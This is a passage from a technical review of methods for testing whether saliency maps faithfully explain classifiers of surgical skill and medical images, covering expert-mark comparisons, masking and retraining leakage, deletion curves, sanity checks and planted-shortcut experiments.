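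Attention may not be necessary for good ratings on the original videos either. Hira and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.78 with attention and 0.75 without it, but the difference is well within the margin of error. When Wan and colleagues rebuilt the network, the version without attention did slightly better. They conclude that attention was unnecessary for this dataset, although they still see a benefit from supervised attention on new data.

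### Comparing a timeline with the moments people mark

Instruments are visible during both good and bad moments, so it would be better to compare heatmaps with the moments that justify the rating. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark those moments.

Their model, SAIS, rates needle handling and needle driving in short clips of surgeons stitching the bladder to the urethra after removing the prostate with a robot. Needle handling counts as low skill if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times. Needle driving counts as low skill if the surgeon adjusts the needle at least four times while pushing it through tissue, or pulls it all the way back out. An earlier paper, *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*, showed examples in which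 the model's attention was highest on frames that fit these criteria.

For the larger comparison, two trained raters marked the relevant moments in clips already labelled as low skill. Kiyasseh and colleagues kept only the moments that both raters had marked, about 30% of a clip, and compared them with SAIS's attention to each frame, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters also marked, and recall is the share of marked frames that the model highlighted. The AUPRC summarises both over all thresholds. A perfect timeline scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.30, the share of frames that both raters marked.

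SAIS scored 0.488 for needle handling and 0.428 for needle driving at the University of Southern California (USC), where its training data came from. Its attention therefore matched the raters better than chance, but far from perfectly. This agreement is stronger evidence than overlap with instruments, because a model would not match the raters this well just by detecting a needle driver.

Comparisons between hospitals need more care because the chance level depends on how much of each clip the raters marked. A hospital with longer marked segments would score higher even with a random timeline. For needle handling, the score was 0.629 at St. Antonius Hospital in Germany and 0.551 at Houston Methodist Hospital. To explain differences between hospitals, Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that surgery at USC was more varied. The length of the marked segments could also affect the "explanation bias"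 they report between groups of surgeons. At USC, the score was 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones. St. Antonius had no such gap, and in Houston the gap was reversed.

They then used the raters' marks for training, in a method called TWIX (training with explanations). TWIX adds a small classifier that predicts from each frame's features whether the raters would mark it. It learns this together with the skill rating, using marks from low-skill clips only. These are the results for needle handling:

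| | USC | St. Antonius | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC of attention, without TWIX | 0.488 | 0.629 | 0.551 |
| AUPRC of attention, with TWIX | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.617 |
| AUPRC of TWIX's own frame predictions | 0.677 | 0.724 | 0.697 |
| AUC of skill rating, without TWIX | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.795 |
| AUC of skill rating, with TWIX | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.794 |

In needle handling, TWIX considerably increased agreement with the raters but barely changed the skill ratings. In needle driving, it had little effect on agreement, but the AUC of the skill rating rose by about 0.03 to 0.04 at all three hospitals. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. Still, if better agreement with the raters had improved the skill ratings, the larger gains should have appeared in needle handling.

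TWIX's own frame predictions agree best with the raters, but they are the least direct explanation of the skill rating. The added classifier predicts whether a rater would mark a frame, and its output doesn't feed into the rating. The two outputs are related because they are computed from shared features, but the rating could still depend on a frame that TWIX scores as unimportant. A reliable list of clumsy moments may be useful to a trainee anyway, as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the score. A companion paper, *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, uses the same method to reduce bias in the ratings themselves.

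Kiyasseh and colleagues recognise a drawback of using human agreement as the standard. A model might find a harmful or helpful habit that experts had overlooked, and this would be counted as an error.

### Earlier benchmarks from chest X-rays

Radiology researchers compared heatmaps with expert annotations on a larger scale before surgical researchers did. Their targets, such as a collapsed lung, are clearer because a radiologist can outline them, which nobody can do for a surgical skill criterion such as "flow of operation".

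*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) included a baseline that surgical studies should copy. The baseline averaged the outlines of collapsed lungs in the training and validation images and used the result as the "heatmap" for every test image. This average had an AUPRC of 0.142, as good as or better than most of the saliency methods. The best saliency method reached 0.224, while a network trained to outline collapsed lungs reached 0.404.

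The surgical equivalent would be the average position of the instruments in other surgeons' videos. This baseline is harder to beat than random pixels because instruments are usually near the middle of the picture. For timelines like SAIS's, the baseline would be the typical position of the marked moments within a clip.

Comparisons with human gaze also need to account for a bias towards the centre of the image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye tracking on chest X-rays and found that each radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the other radiologists' gaze than to a general preference for the centre. Some apparent agreement between a heatmap and an expert can therefore arise because both are concentrated on the middle of the image.

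Later benchmarks, such as the recent *MedicalPatchNet*, often use the hit rate, the proportion of images in which the hottest point falls inside the expert's outline. The measure is simple but favours large findings. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that their convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps hit an enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the hospital where they trained it. For thickening of the lining around the lungs, the rate at two Vietnamese hospitals was 5%. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the network's hit rate was 57.5% and the radiologists' was 88.8%.

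Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a prediction is more likely to be correct when its map looks sensible. For each image, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated in the chest. At the training hospital, 63.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated heat raised this to 64.8%. At the Vietnamese hospitals, the same selection lowered the false share from 56.6% to 50.3%, but keeping the half with the highest model confidence lowered it to 42.1%. Adding heat concentration to a confidence-based error detector did not raise its AUC by more than 0.011 at any site.

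They explain this with the same identity that makes a class activation map exact. The map rearranges the evidence in the class score, and a confident false finding is also based on strong evidence inside the chest. A novice wrongly rated "expert" could likewise have a heatmap centred on the needle driver. Cheng and colleagues' JIGSAWS data could be used to test directly whether the trials with the most overlap also have the predicted scores closest to the expert's.

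## Masking, deletion and retraining tests

Researchers can test whether a network uses the moments a heatmap highlights by altering those moments and seeing whether the rating changes. Unlike measuring where a heatmap falls, this changes the network's input. VBA-Net's developers ran an experiment of this kind and concluded that their maps are valid.

### VBA-Net's masking test

The developers multiplied each trial's tool coordinates by its map, which has one value per second, and retrained the network from scratch on the masked trials. They reasoned that if the maps highlight the parts that matter, masking should make passes and failures easier to tell apart.

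The evaluation used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the trials into ten parts and uses each part to test a network trained on the other nine. A one-sided Wilcoxon test on the ten pairs of results checked whether performance had risen.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| Share of passes recognised | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Share of failures recognised | 92.5% | 99.0% |

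All three increases were statistically significant. With 2,055 trials, errors fell from about 100 to about 6. *Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning* takes this as evidence that the maps highlight the essential parts of the sequence.

The Wilcoxon test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't identify the cause. The maps may have filtered out distracting moments, as the developers believe, but they may also have leaked the answer to the second network.

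Multiplying the input coordinates by the map doesn't hide a moment either, because it changes the tool's position. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1, a map value of 0.5 moves a tool from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.3), and a value of 0 moves it to the corner at (0, 0). The second network therefore receives a new path, whose shape depends partly on the map.

### Perfect accuracy on identical trials

Suppose every trial in a dataset is the same recording, $x = (3,1,2,4)$, with half of the copies labelled "novice" and half "expert". No network can exceed 50% accuracy. Let the last layer have the feature maps $A_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ and $A_2 = (0,0,0,1)$, with weights $(1,0)$ for novice and $(0,1)$ for expert. Both logits are 0.25, so the network gives the two classes equal probability. The class activation maps still differ, with $(1,0,0,0)$ for novice and $(0,0,0,1)$ for expert.

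Multiplying each trial by the map for its true class turns the novice trials into $(3,0,0,0)$ and the expert trials into $(0,0,0,4)$. A new network can then classify all of them correctly by checking which end is zero. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, even though the first network learned nothing and the highlighted moments are unrelated to skill. Random weights would work just as well, as long as they gave the two classes different maps.

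Using the map for the predicted class would prevent the leak in this example. The first network would produce the same map for identical recordings, so the masked trials would still be identical.

But predicted-class maps can also leak labels if the network that made them was trained on the test trials. Suppose the recordings differ slightly and a coin toss decides each label. A large network can memorise the labels of its training trials and so predict them all correctly. If a developer trains one such network on the whole dataset, makes every map with it and only then splits the masked trials into folds, the maps of the test trials can reveal the memorised labels.

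| Class used for the map | Had the mapping network trained on the test trials? | Possible accuracy after masking, with coin-toss labels |
|---|---|---|
| True class | Yes or no | 100% |
| Predicted class | Yes | 100% |
| Predicted class | No | About 50% |

With real data, even the safest arrangement can pass the first network's prediction to the second. The average of an unscaled class activation map is the logit minus the bias, so multiplying a trial by its map can encode the first network's score in the trial. For VBA-Net, a second network that only copied the first network's predictions would be right about 95% of the time. To reach 99.7%, it would also have to correct nearly all of the first network's errors.

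Masking that didn't leak the test labels could in principle produce some of that gain in accuracy by making the trials easier to learn from. It couldn't add information about the label, because each masked test trial would depend only on the original trial and a network that had never seen its label. A jump to almost perfect accuracy is easier to explain if the maps were made for the true class, or by a network that had trained on the test trials.

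The published article and the supplement in its 2022 preprint don't specify either point, so the result could have come from good maps or worthless ones.

### Leakage in image classifiers

In *Attribution Mask*, Lee and Chang (2021) reported very similar numbers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied every training and test image by a mask made for its correct label, repeated the masking several times, and trained new networks on the results. One network's accuracy rose from 95.1% to between 99.8% and 100%.

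Lee and Chang conclude that their masks filter out irrelevant parts of the image. However, their weakest network's accuracy rose from 83.3% on the original images to 99.9% after two rounds of masking, without retraining. The network seems unlikely to have found the relevant parts of nearly all the images it had misclassified. The masks contained the correct answer, which is a simpler explanation for the improvement.

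*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case of leakage in a method that trains two networks together. A selector chooses the important pixels of an image, and a classifier receives only those pixels. On handwritten digits, the classifier reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel. That pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector sees the whole image and can signal the digit through the pixel's position, choosing one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The classifier learns which digit each position stands for.

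Class activation maps aren't trained to send such a code, but ordinary heatmaps can still carry one. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, turned heatmaps of CIFAR-10 images into black-and-white masks and trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

### Controls for a masking test

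VBA-Net's developers could separate filtering from leakage by repeating their test with different masks:

- **The maps alone.** Replace all tool coordinates with 1 before masking. If accuracy stays near 99.7%, the second network doesn't need the surgeon's movements.
- **Maps swapped within a class.** Give each failed trial the map of another failed trial, stretched to the right length, and do the same for passes. The maps then no longer fit the moments but still differ by class. High accuracy would point to leakage.
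- **Maps swapped across all trials.** This also removes the link with the class, so any remaining improvement would come from the masking process itself.
- **Maps from an untrained network.** If these are made for the true class and also raise accuracy, the improvement doesn't depend on anything the network learned.
- **Maps for one fixed class.** Using the "pass" map for every trial means that the choice of map can't reveal the label. The network that makes the maps must still not have seen the test trials.

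*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) used random relevance maps as a baseline for real ones when removing parts of brain recordings and retraining.

Jethani and colleagues propose a different safeguard, EVAL-X, which trains the second network on inputs where each feature is kept or hidden at random with equal probability. The positions of the gaps are then unrelated to the class, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from them. After training, the researcher tests the network on inputs masked according to the explanation. For a skill classifier, this would mean hiding random seconds during training and using the heatmap only in the final test.

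### Deletion and insertion curves

Most tests remove what a map highlights and check that the score falls. *RISE* (2018) introduced two widely used versions, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the probability of the class being explained.
2. Rank the positions from hottest to coldest.
3. Remove the hottest few, run the same network again and record the new probability.
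4. Repeat until nothing is left, and measure the area under the curve of probabilities.

A good map produces a steep early drop and a small area. Suppose a network rates a four-segment trial "novice" with a probability of 0.9. Removing the segments one at a time in the first map's order lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the second map's order lowers it to 0.85, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The areas, scaled so that a constant probability of 1 would give 1, are 0.38 and 0.64. The first map is better at finding the segments that support the rating.

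Insertion starts with an empty input and adds the hottest positions first. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is better.

Neither version retrains the network, so a second network can't learn a code from the masks. But the original network may still respond to the shape of a gap. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that the outline of a blacked-out object helps image classifiers guess what was there, especially for distinctive shapes such as sunglasses. A black patch shaped like a needle driver could have the same effect.

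The deletion and insertion curves can also rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to a real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. *TimeREISE* (2022), which applied both tests to time series, found instead that noisy, spiky maps did well on insertion. Its insertion test starts from a recording filled with average values. For a tool path, that would be a tool held in one place for the entire trial, which is as artificial as a black image.

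### Removing and retraining

A falling score may show only that the network has never seen an image with holes in it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this with remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test input.
2. Replace the hottest 10%, say, of each input with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training inputs, and measure its accuracy on the altered test inputs.
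4. Repeat for larger shares, training several networks each time to average out chance.

In a retraining test, a new network is trained on inputs with the map's highest-ranked positions removed, so a drop in accuracy means that useful information has been lost. The drop should be larger than the drop from removing random positions, which is a demanding standard. According to Jethani and colleagues, ROAR showed that many gradient-based maps were often no better than random ones.

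ROAR and VBA-Net's test both retrain the network, and in both, the pattern of altered positions can itself reveal the class. This leakage biases the tests in opposite directions. ROAR removes the positions the map highlights, so accuracy should fall if the map is good. If the pattern of removed positions reveals the class, accuracy stays high and a good map looks bad. VBA-Net's test emphasises the highlighted positions, so accuracy should rise if the map is good, but leakage can cause the same rise when the map is bad.

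Rong and colleagues describe the leak with an identity from information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered input, and let $I(a;b)$ measure how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which researchers want to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third would cancel the second if the mask could not be detected in the altered input. When black or grey pixels mark the holes, the mask is plainly visible, so the third term is close to zero and the information leaked by the mask remains in the total.

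If a model's attention peaks at different times for residents and attending surgeons, as in Mao and colleagues' depth-only model, a network retrained on videos with those peaks blacked out could tell the two groups apart from the timing of the blackouts alone.

ROAR can also underrate a faithful map when evidence is repeated, because it measures what a new network can still learn from the data, which may differ from what the original network used. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For example, a surgeon's tremor might be visible throughout a trial, while the original network relies on only a few moments of it. A faithful map would highlight those moments, but a network retrained without them could still detect the tremor in the rest of the trial.

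### Why smooth maps have an advantage

The shape of the removed area can matter more than its position. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed random parts of photographs of birds and retrained a network. They removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle of the same total area:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
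| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither removal used any information from the network, but ROAR would rank the rectangle far above the pixels. Song and colleagues then smoothed the maps of several explanation methods without using the network or the image. Smoothing can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with another.

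Class activation maps and Grad-CAM maps are also smooth because they are enlarged from coarse grids. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method on ROAR and suggests smoothness as the reason. After smoothing, the paper's own maps performed about as well as Grad-CAM's. Scattered random pixels are therefore too easy a baseline for a skill classifier's heatmap. A fairer baseline is a random grid of the same size, enlarged in the same way, or the map from a different trial.

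### Filling the holes

Researchers can also make the holes less conspicuous. In a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and add a little noise. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they retrained the network each time, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill value and 0.61 with the new filling.

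The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal, and skipping it cut the computing time by about 99%. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD next to the standard curves because of leakage. But ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, smoothing improved the ROAD results even more often than the ROAR results, in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

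Surgical skill poses a further problem, because the data that replaces a deleted segment can itself look skilled or clumsy. If a researcher deletes three seconds of a tool's path and joins the ends with a straight line, the tool seems to move smoothly between them. A network that rates smooth movement highly may then raise its rating whichever three seconds are deleted. Setting the coordinates to zero has the opposite effect, because the tool appears to jump into a corner and back.

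Deleting the highlighted seconds shortens the trial. In VBA-Net's main dataset, passed trials lasted 73.5 seconds on average and failed trials 161.9 seconds, so removing half of a typical failed trial would leave it about as long as a typical passed one. If the network responds to duration, its prediction could then change regardless of what was removed. Each deletion therefore needs a comparison with the same kind of deletion at random moments in the same trial.

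### Blanking, freezing and shuffling video

In video, researchers can remove one cue at a time. The three simplest changes test different things:

| Change | Cue removed | What remains | New artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the hot region | Appearance and movement in that region | The rest of the frame, and the outline of the gap | A patch with hard edges |
| Freeze the hot period by repeating one frame | Movement during that period | The look of the instruments, and the trial's length | A sudden pause, then a jump |
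| Shuffle the frames in the hot period | The order of events, and smooth movement | The same images, and the trial's length | Jerky movement |

If blanking the needle driver lowers an "expert" score, the network might be using how the instrument moves, or it might recognise a particular surgeon's glove or instrument. Freezing the region the map highlights while the rest of the video plays would help to separate these explanations. If the score hardly changes, the network probably relies on how the region looks. A drop would suggest that it relies on movement, though the freeze might also resemble hesitation.

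The right way to shuffle depends on the network. Funke and colleagues' model averages the outputs of separate snippets, so shuffling whole snippets can't change its rating, but shuffling frames within a snippet can. Neither kind of shuffling changes the rating from a network that rates every frame separately and averages the results. Shuffling frames also makes an expert's movements look jerky, so a lower score doesn't prove that the order of events mattered. Playing the period backwards is a useful comparison because it changes the order but keeps the movement smooth.

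A fixed camera, as in AIxSuture, makes it easier to blank the hot region cleanly. The researcher can fill it with background from a moment when nothing was in front of it, instead of painting it black. The video still looks unnatural, since a needle might now move without a hand, but it has no hard-edged patch showing the instrument's outline.

### Occlusion of surgical images in *SurgXBench*

For *SurgXBench*, Cheng and colleagues used blanking on models that identify instruments and actions rather than rate skill. Besides the mismatch between a heatmap and a grasper, they found one in PeskaVLP, another model trained on surgical videos. PeskaVLP was the best of the six models tested at recognising the hook, but when it was right, on average only 7.6% of the hottest area of its heatmap fell inside the boxes around instruments.

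Cheng and colleagues ran the occlusion test on SurgVLP, the model from the grasper example, using frames from two operations. They included only frames for which the model's top five predictions contained a correct combination of instrument, action and target, such as scissors cutting tissue. They made a Grad-CAM map for each frame, blacked out the 20% of the frame that the map marked as hottest, and ran the model again. In 28.2% of the frames, the top five predictions no longer contained a correct combination.

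They also show individual frames. In one, blacking out an area away from the instrument made the model's answer wrong. In another, the answer stayed correct even though the black area covered the instrument. They conclude that surgical models often rely on weak contextual cues, perhaps because the narration in their training videos describes whole clips rather than single frames.

The second frame is good evidence that the model could reach that answer without seeing the instrument. The figure of 28.2% is harder to interpret, because the paper reports no comparison with black patches in random places. If random patches had removed the correct answer in only 5% of frames, the maps would have marked regions that mattered to the model's answer, but at 28% they would have been no better than chance. Because the test counts the top five guesses, it also misses cases where the correct answer drops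 from first place to fifth.

A more direct test of the claim about context would be to black out the instrument boxes in every frame and compare the loss in performance with that from blacking out equally large areas of tissue. The result wouldn't depend on whether Grad-CAM was faithful.

### Testing the map of a single trial

Deletion scores are usually averages over many inputs, but a trainee receives the map of one trial. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether such scores are reliable for individual maps. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier, four explanation methods and a simple edge detector as a baseline. Their scores included the average fall in the network's output as they removed pixels in the order given by the map, and the correlation between each pixel's map value and the change in output when they altered only that pixel.

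The scores varied widely between images and could be unreliable for individual maps. They also depended on details such as whether the missing pixels were replaced with an average colour or a random one. Different scores did not seem to measure the same property. Tomsett and colleagues therefore warn that rankings of explanation methods based on these scores can be untrustworthy. ROAR doesn't help with individual maps, because it gives one accuracy figure for a whole dataset.

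A developer can still test a single trial's map by comparing it with other maps on the same trial. For example, the developer can take the maps of 99 other trials with the same predicted class, rescale them to this trial's length and use each one to compute a deletion curve for this trial. If the trial's own map gives one of the five smallest areas under the curve out of 100, it identifies the moments that matter in this trial better than a typical map for that class does. If it ranks fortieth, it is little more useful to the trainee than a map from another trial. Repeating the comparison with a second way of filling the gaps would show whether the ranking depends on how they are filled.

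## Testing maps on models whose reliance is known

Deletion tests can rank one map above another, but the correct map is still unknown. Researchers can address this by building the network or its training data so that they know in advance what the network relies on, or at least cannot rely on. A map that contradicts this knowledge is wrong, even if it looks sensible. Almost all such experiments use photographs or X-rays rather than surgical video.

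### Scrambling the weights and the labels

An explanation of a network has to depend on that network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some popular saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any network. They proposed two tests to identify methods that behave like edge detectors.

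In the parameter test, the researcher replaces the learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output layer to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map still looks the same when every weight is random, it can't have been explaining what the network learned.

The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps give no information about how images and labels are related.

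Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Grad-CAM failed, and its maps did not change however many weights were randomized. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation to add pixel-level detail, and guided backpropagation also failed when tested alone. Guided Grad-CAM can show a suture thread more sharply than a coarse Grad-CAM grid allows, but the thread's outline could appear whether or not the network had learned anything about the thread.

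Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, one ImageNet network's Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as did the maps from the two methods that failed.

### What a pass or a failure means

A map can pass the parameter test and still be wrong, because the test only rules out maps that don't depend on the network's weights. In the earlier example with the score $3A(1) - A(2)$, Grad-CAM peaked at the position that lowered the score. That map would still pass, because changing the weights would change it. Random noise would also pass if the weights were used to seed the generator.

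Failing the test is ambiguous too, because a map can barely change under random weights and still be accurate. In the worked example, the feature maps were $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0,0)$, and the novice weights $(2,1)$ gave the map $(8,2,0,0)$. Random weights of $(1.5, 0.5)$ give $(6,1,0,0)$. Divided by their maximum, the two maps are $(1, 0.25, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0.17, 0, 0)$, which look almost identical, although each describes its own network exactly. Heat can appear only where the features are active, which in a video of instruments moving over a plain practice pad may be mostly on the instruments.

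In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) similarly argue that a trained network and a random one may both highlight a handwritten digit, and both maps may be right, because the picture contains nothing else. They therefore designed tasks in which the obvious object was not always the relevant one. In one experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps differed visibly from a random network's.

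The method that failed in 2018 passed on a different task. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the earlier failure may reflect the choice of images more than the method, and that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. They tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so their findings don't change the result for Grad-CAM.

The result of such a test also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods on three detectors and scored how much the maps changed when the weights were randomized. All four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On the third, two methods scored 5 and two scored 1. The scores come from judging 15 detections by eye, and none of the methods was a class activation map. Still, they support the view in *Is Task-Agnostic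 Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) that no result from such a test holds for a method on every task.

The fact that Grad-CAM passed the parameter test on photographs therefore doesn't show that it would pass on a 3D network trained on suturing. Developers would have to run the test on their own model, which takes little compute because it needs no retraining.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

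Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG16, an image classifier with dense layers after its last feature maps. They removed the final pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then fixed at zero every weight in the first dense layer that was attached to the bottom nine rows of cells.

Cells in the top five rows still responded to some pixels further down because of their receptive fields, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. This dead zone covers 24% of the image. The network was still a realistic classifier, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% without the blocked weights.

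The test used 200 pictures of two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the dead zone. Half were stacked photographs and half came from an image generator. For a map $G$, the score is

$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in \text{dead zone}} G(i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} G(i)^2}}$$

A correct map scores 0. A completely flat map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%, which is a useful reference point for the results:

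| Method | Stacked photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted an animal in the dead zone, which the network could not use, because these methods give each feature map a single weight. If fur in the upper part of the picture supports the predicted class, the feature map for fur gets a positive weight, and the heatmap highlights fur in the dead zone too. HiResCAM avoids this because the gradients of the blocked cells are zero.

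HiResCAM makes the opposite error. Its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the output. The pixels in between influence the prediction through the cells above them. A blank area on a HiResCAM map therefore does not prove that the network did not use that part of the image.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Half of the linear weights are zero, so the network can't use the lower half of the image, and all the other weights are random. If there are more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value at each position is at least

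$$C\,\lVert m \rVert$$

where $m$ is the patch of pixels under that position, $\lVert m \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and $C$ is a positive constant. In plain terms, an untrained network should on average show some heat wherever the picture isn't black, including where the network can't see.

The bound is larger for brighter patches, and a metal instrument under a surgical light is often bright. The theorem covers only this simple network before training. Cheng and colleagues compared their maps' instrument overlap with that of random pixels, but the theorem suggests that a map from an untrained copy of their network could be a harder baseline to beat.

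The same error can occur in maps of skill classifiers that use an LSTM. Developers could test for it by training a version in which the features from the last minute of each recording never reach the LSTM. Any heat the map showed in that minute would be false. Averaging the gradients within each frame would correctly leave the minute blank, but averaging them over the whole recording could produce heat there.

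### Planting a shortcut

A dead zone shows whether a map marks something irrelevant. To test whether a map reveals a shortcut, researchers add one to the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background.

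To check that the network had learned to rely on the planted cue, they took images without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue and counted how many switched to the altered class. They considered a network to rely on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and cue.

The four heatmap methods all assign importance directly to pixels, so the main results don't cover Grad-CAM. These are the SSIM values for the tag on hand X-rays, where 1 means identical maps:

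| Maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Relying network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Relying and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

A user who suspects the tag can map a tagged image and find heat on the tag, but this could be a false alarm because the maps of normal networks also marked it. A user who has no suspicion may only look at untagged images, where the maps can't show heat on a tag. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so three of the methods produced different maps for the two networks. However, a user can't tell from that difference which network is flawed or why. All the methods worked poorly for the blur, even when the user knew about it.

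The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. Warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the median for the heatmap group. The only group that clearly rejected these networks, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests a network's response to a concept the user names, such as "tag".

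Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to using SSIM. They made ideal heatmaps that marked exactly the shortcut and random ones of pure noise. When they compared networks that relied on the shortcut with normal ones, using images without the shortcut, SSIM was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it hardly distinguished the ideal maps from noise.

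They proposed training a classifier to detect from a heatmap whether a network relied on a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones on images of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. The classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on images of the affected class without the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

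So heatmaps can contain information that people often can't see about a hidden shortcut, including one without a location. This doesn't help the developer of a single skill classifier much, because reading the maps this way took 140 training networks whose reliance was already known.

### Shortcuts that maps did expose

Outside these experiments, heatmaps have sometimes exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compared two melanoma classifiers, each with an AUC of 85%. Grad-CAM and SHAP maps showed that one was using the dark corners of the images. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites a similar finding that networks detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of the disease.

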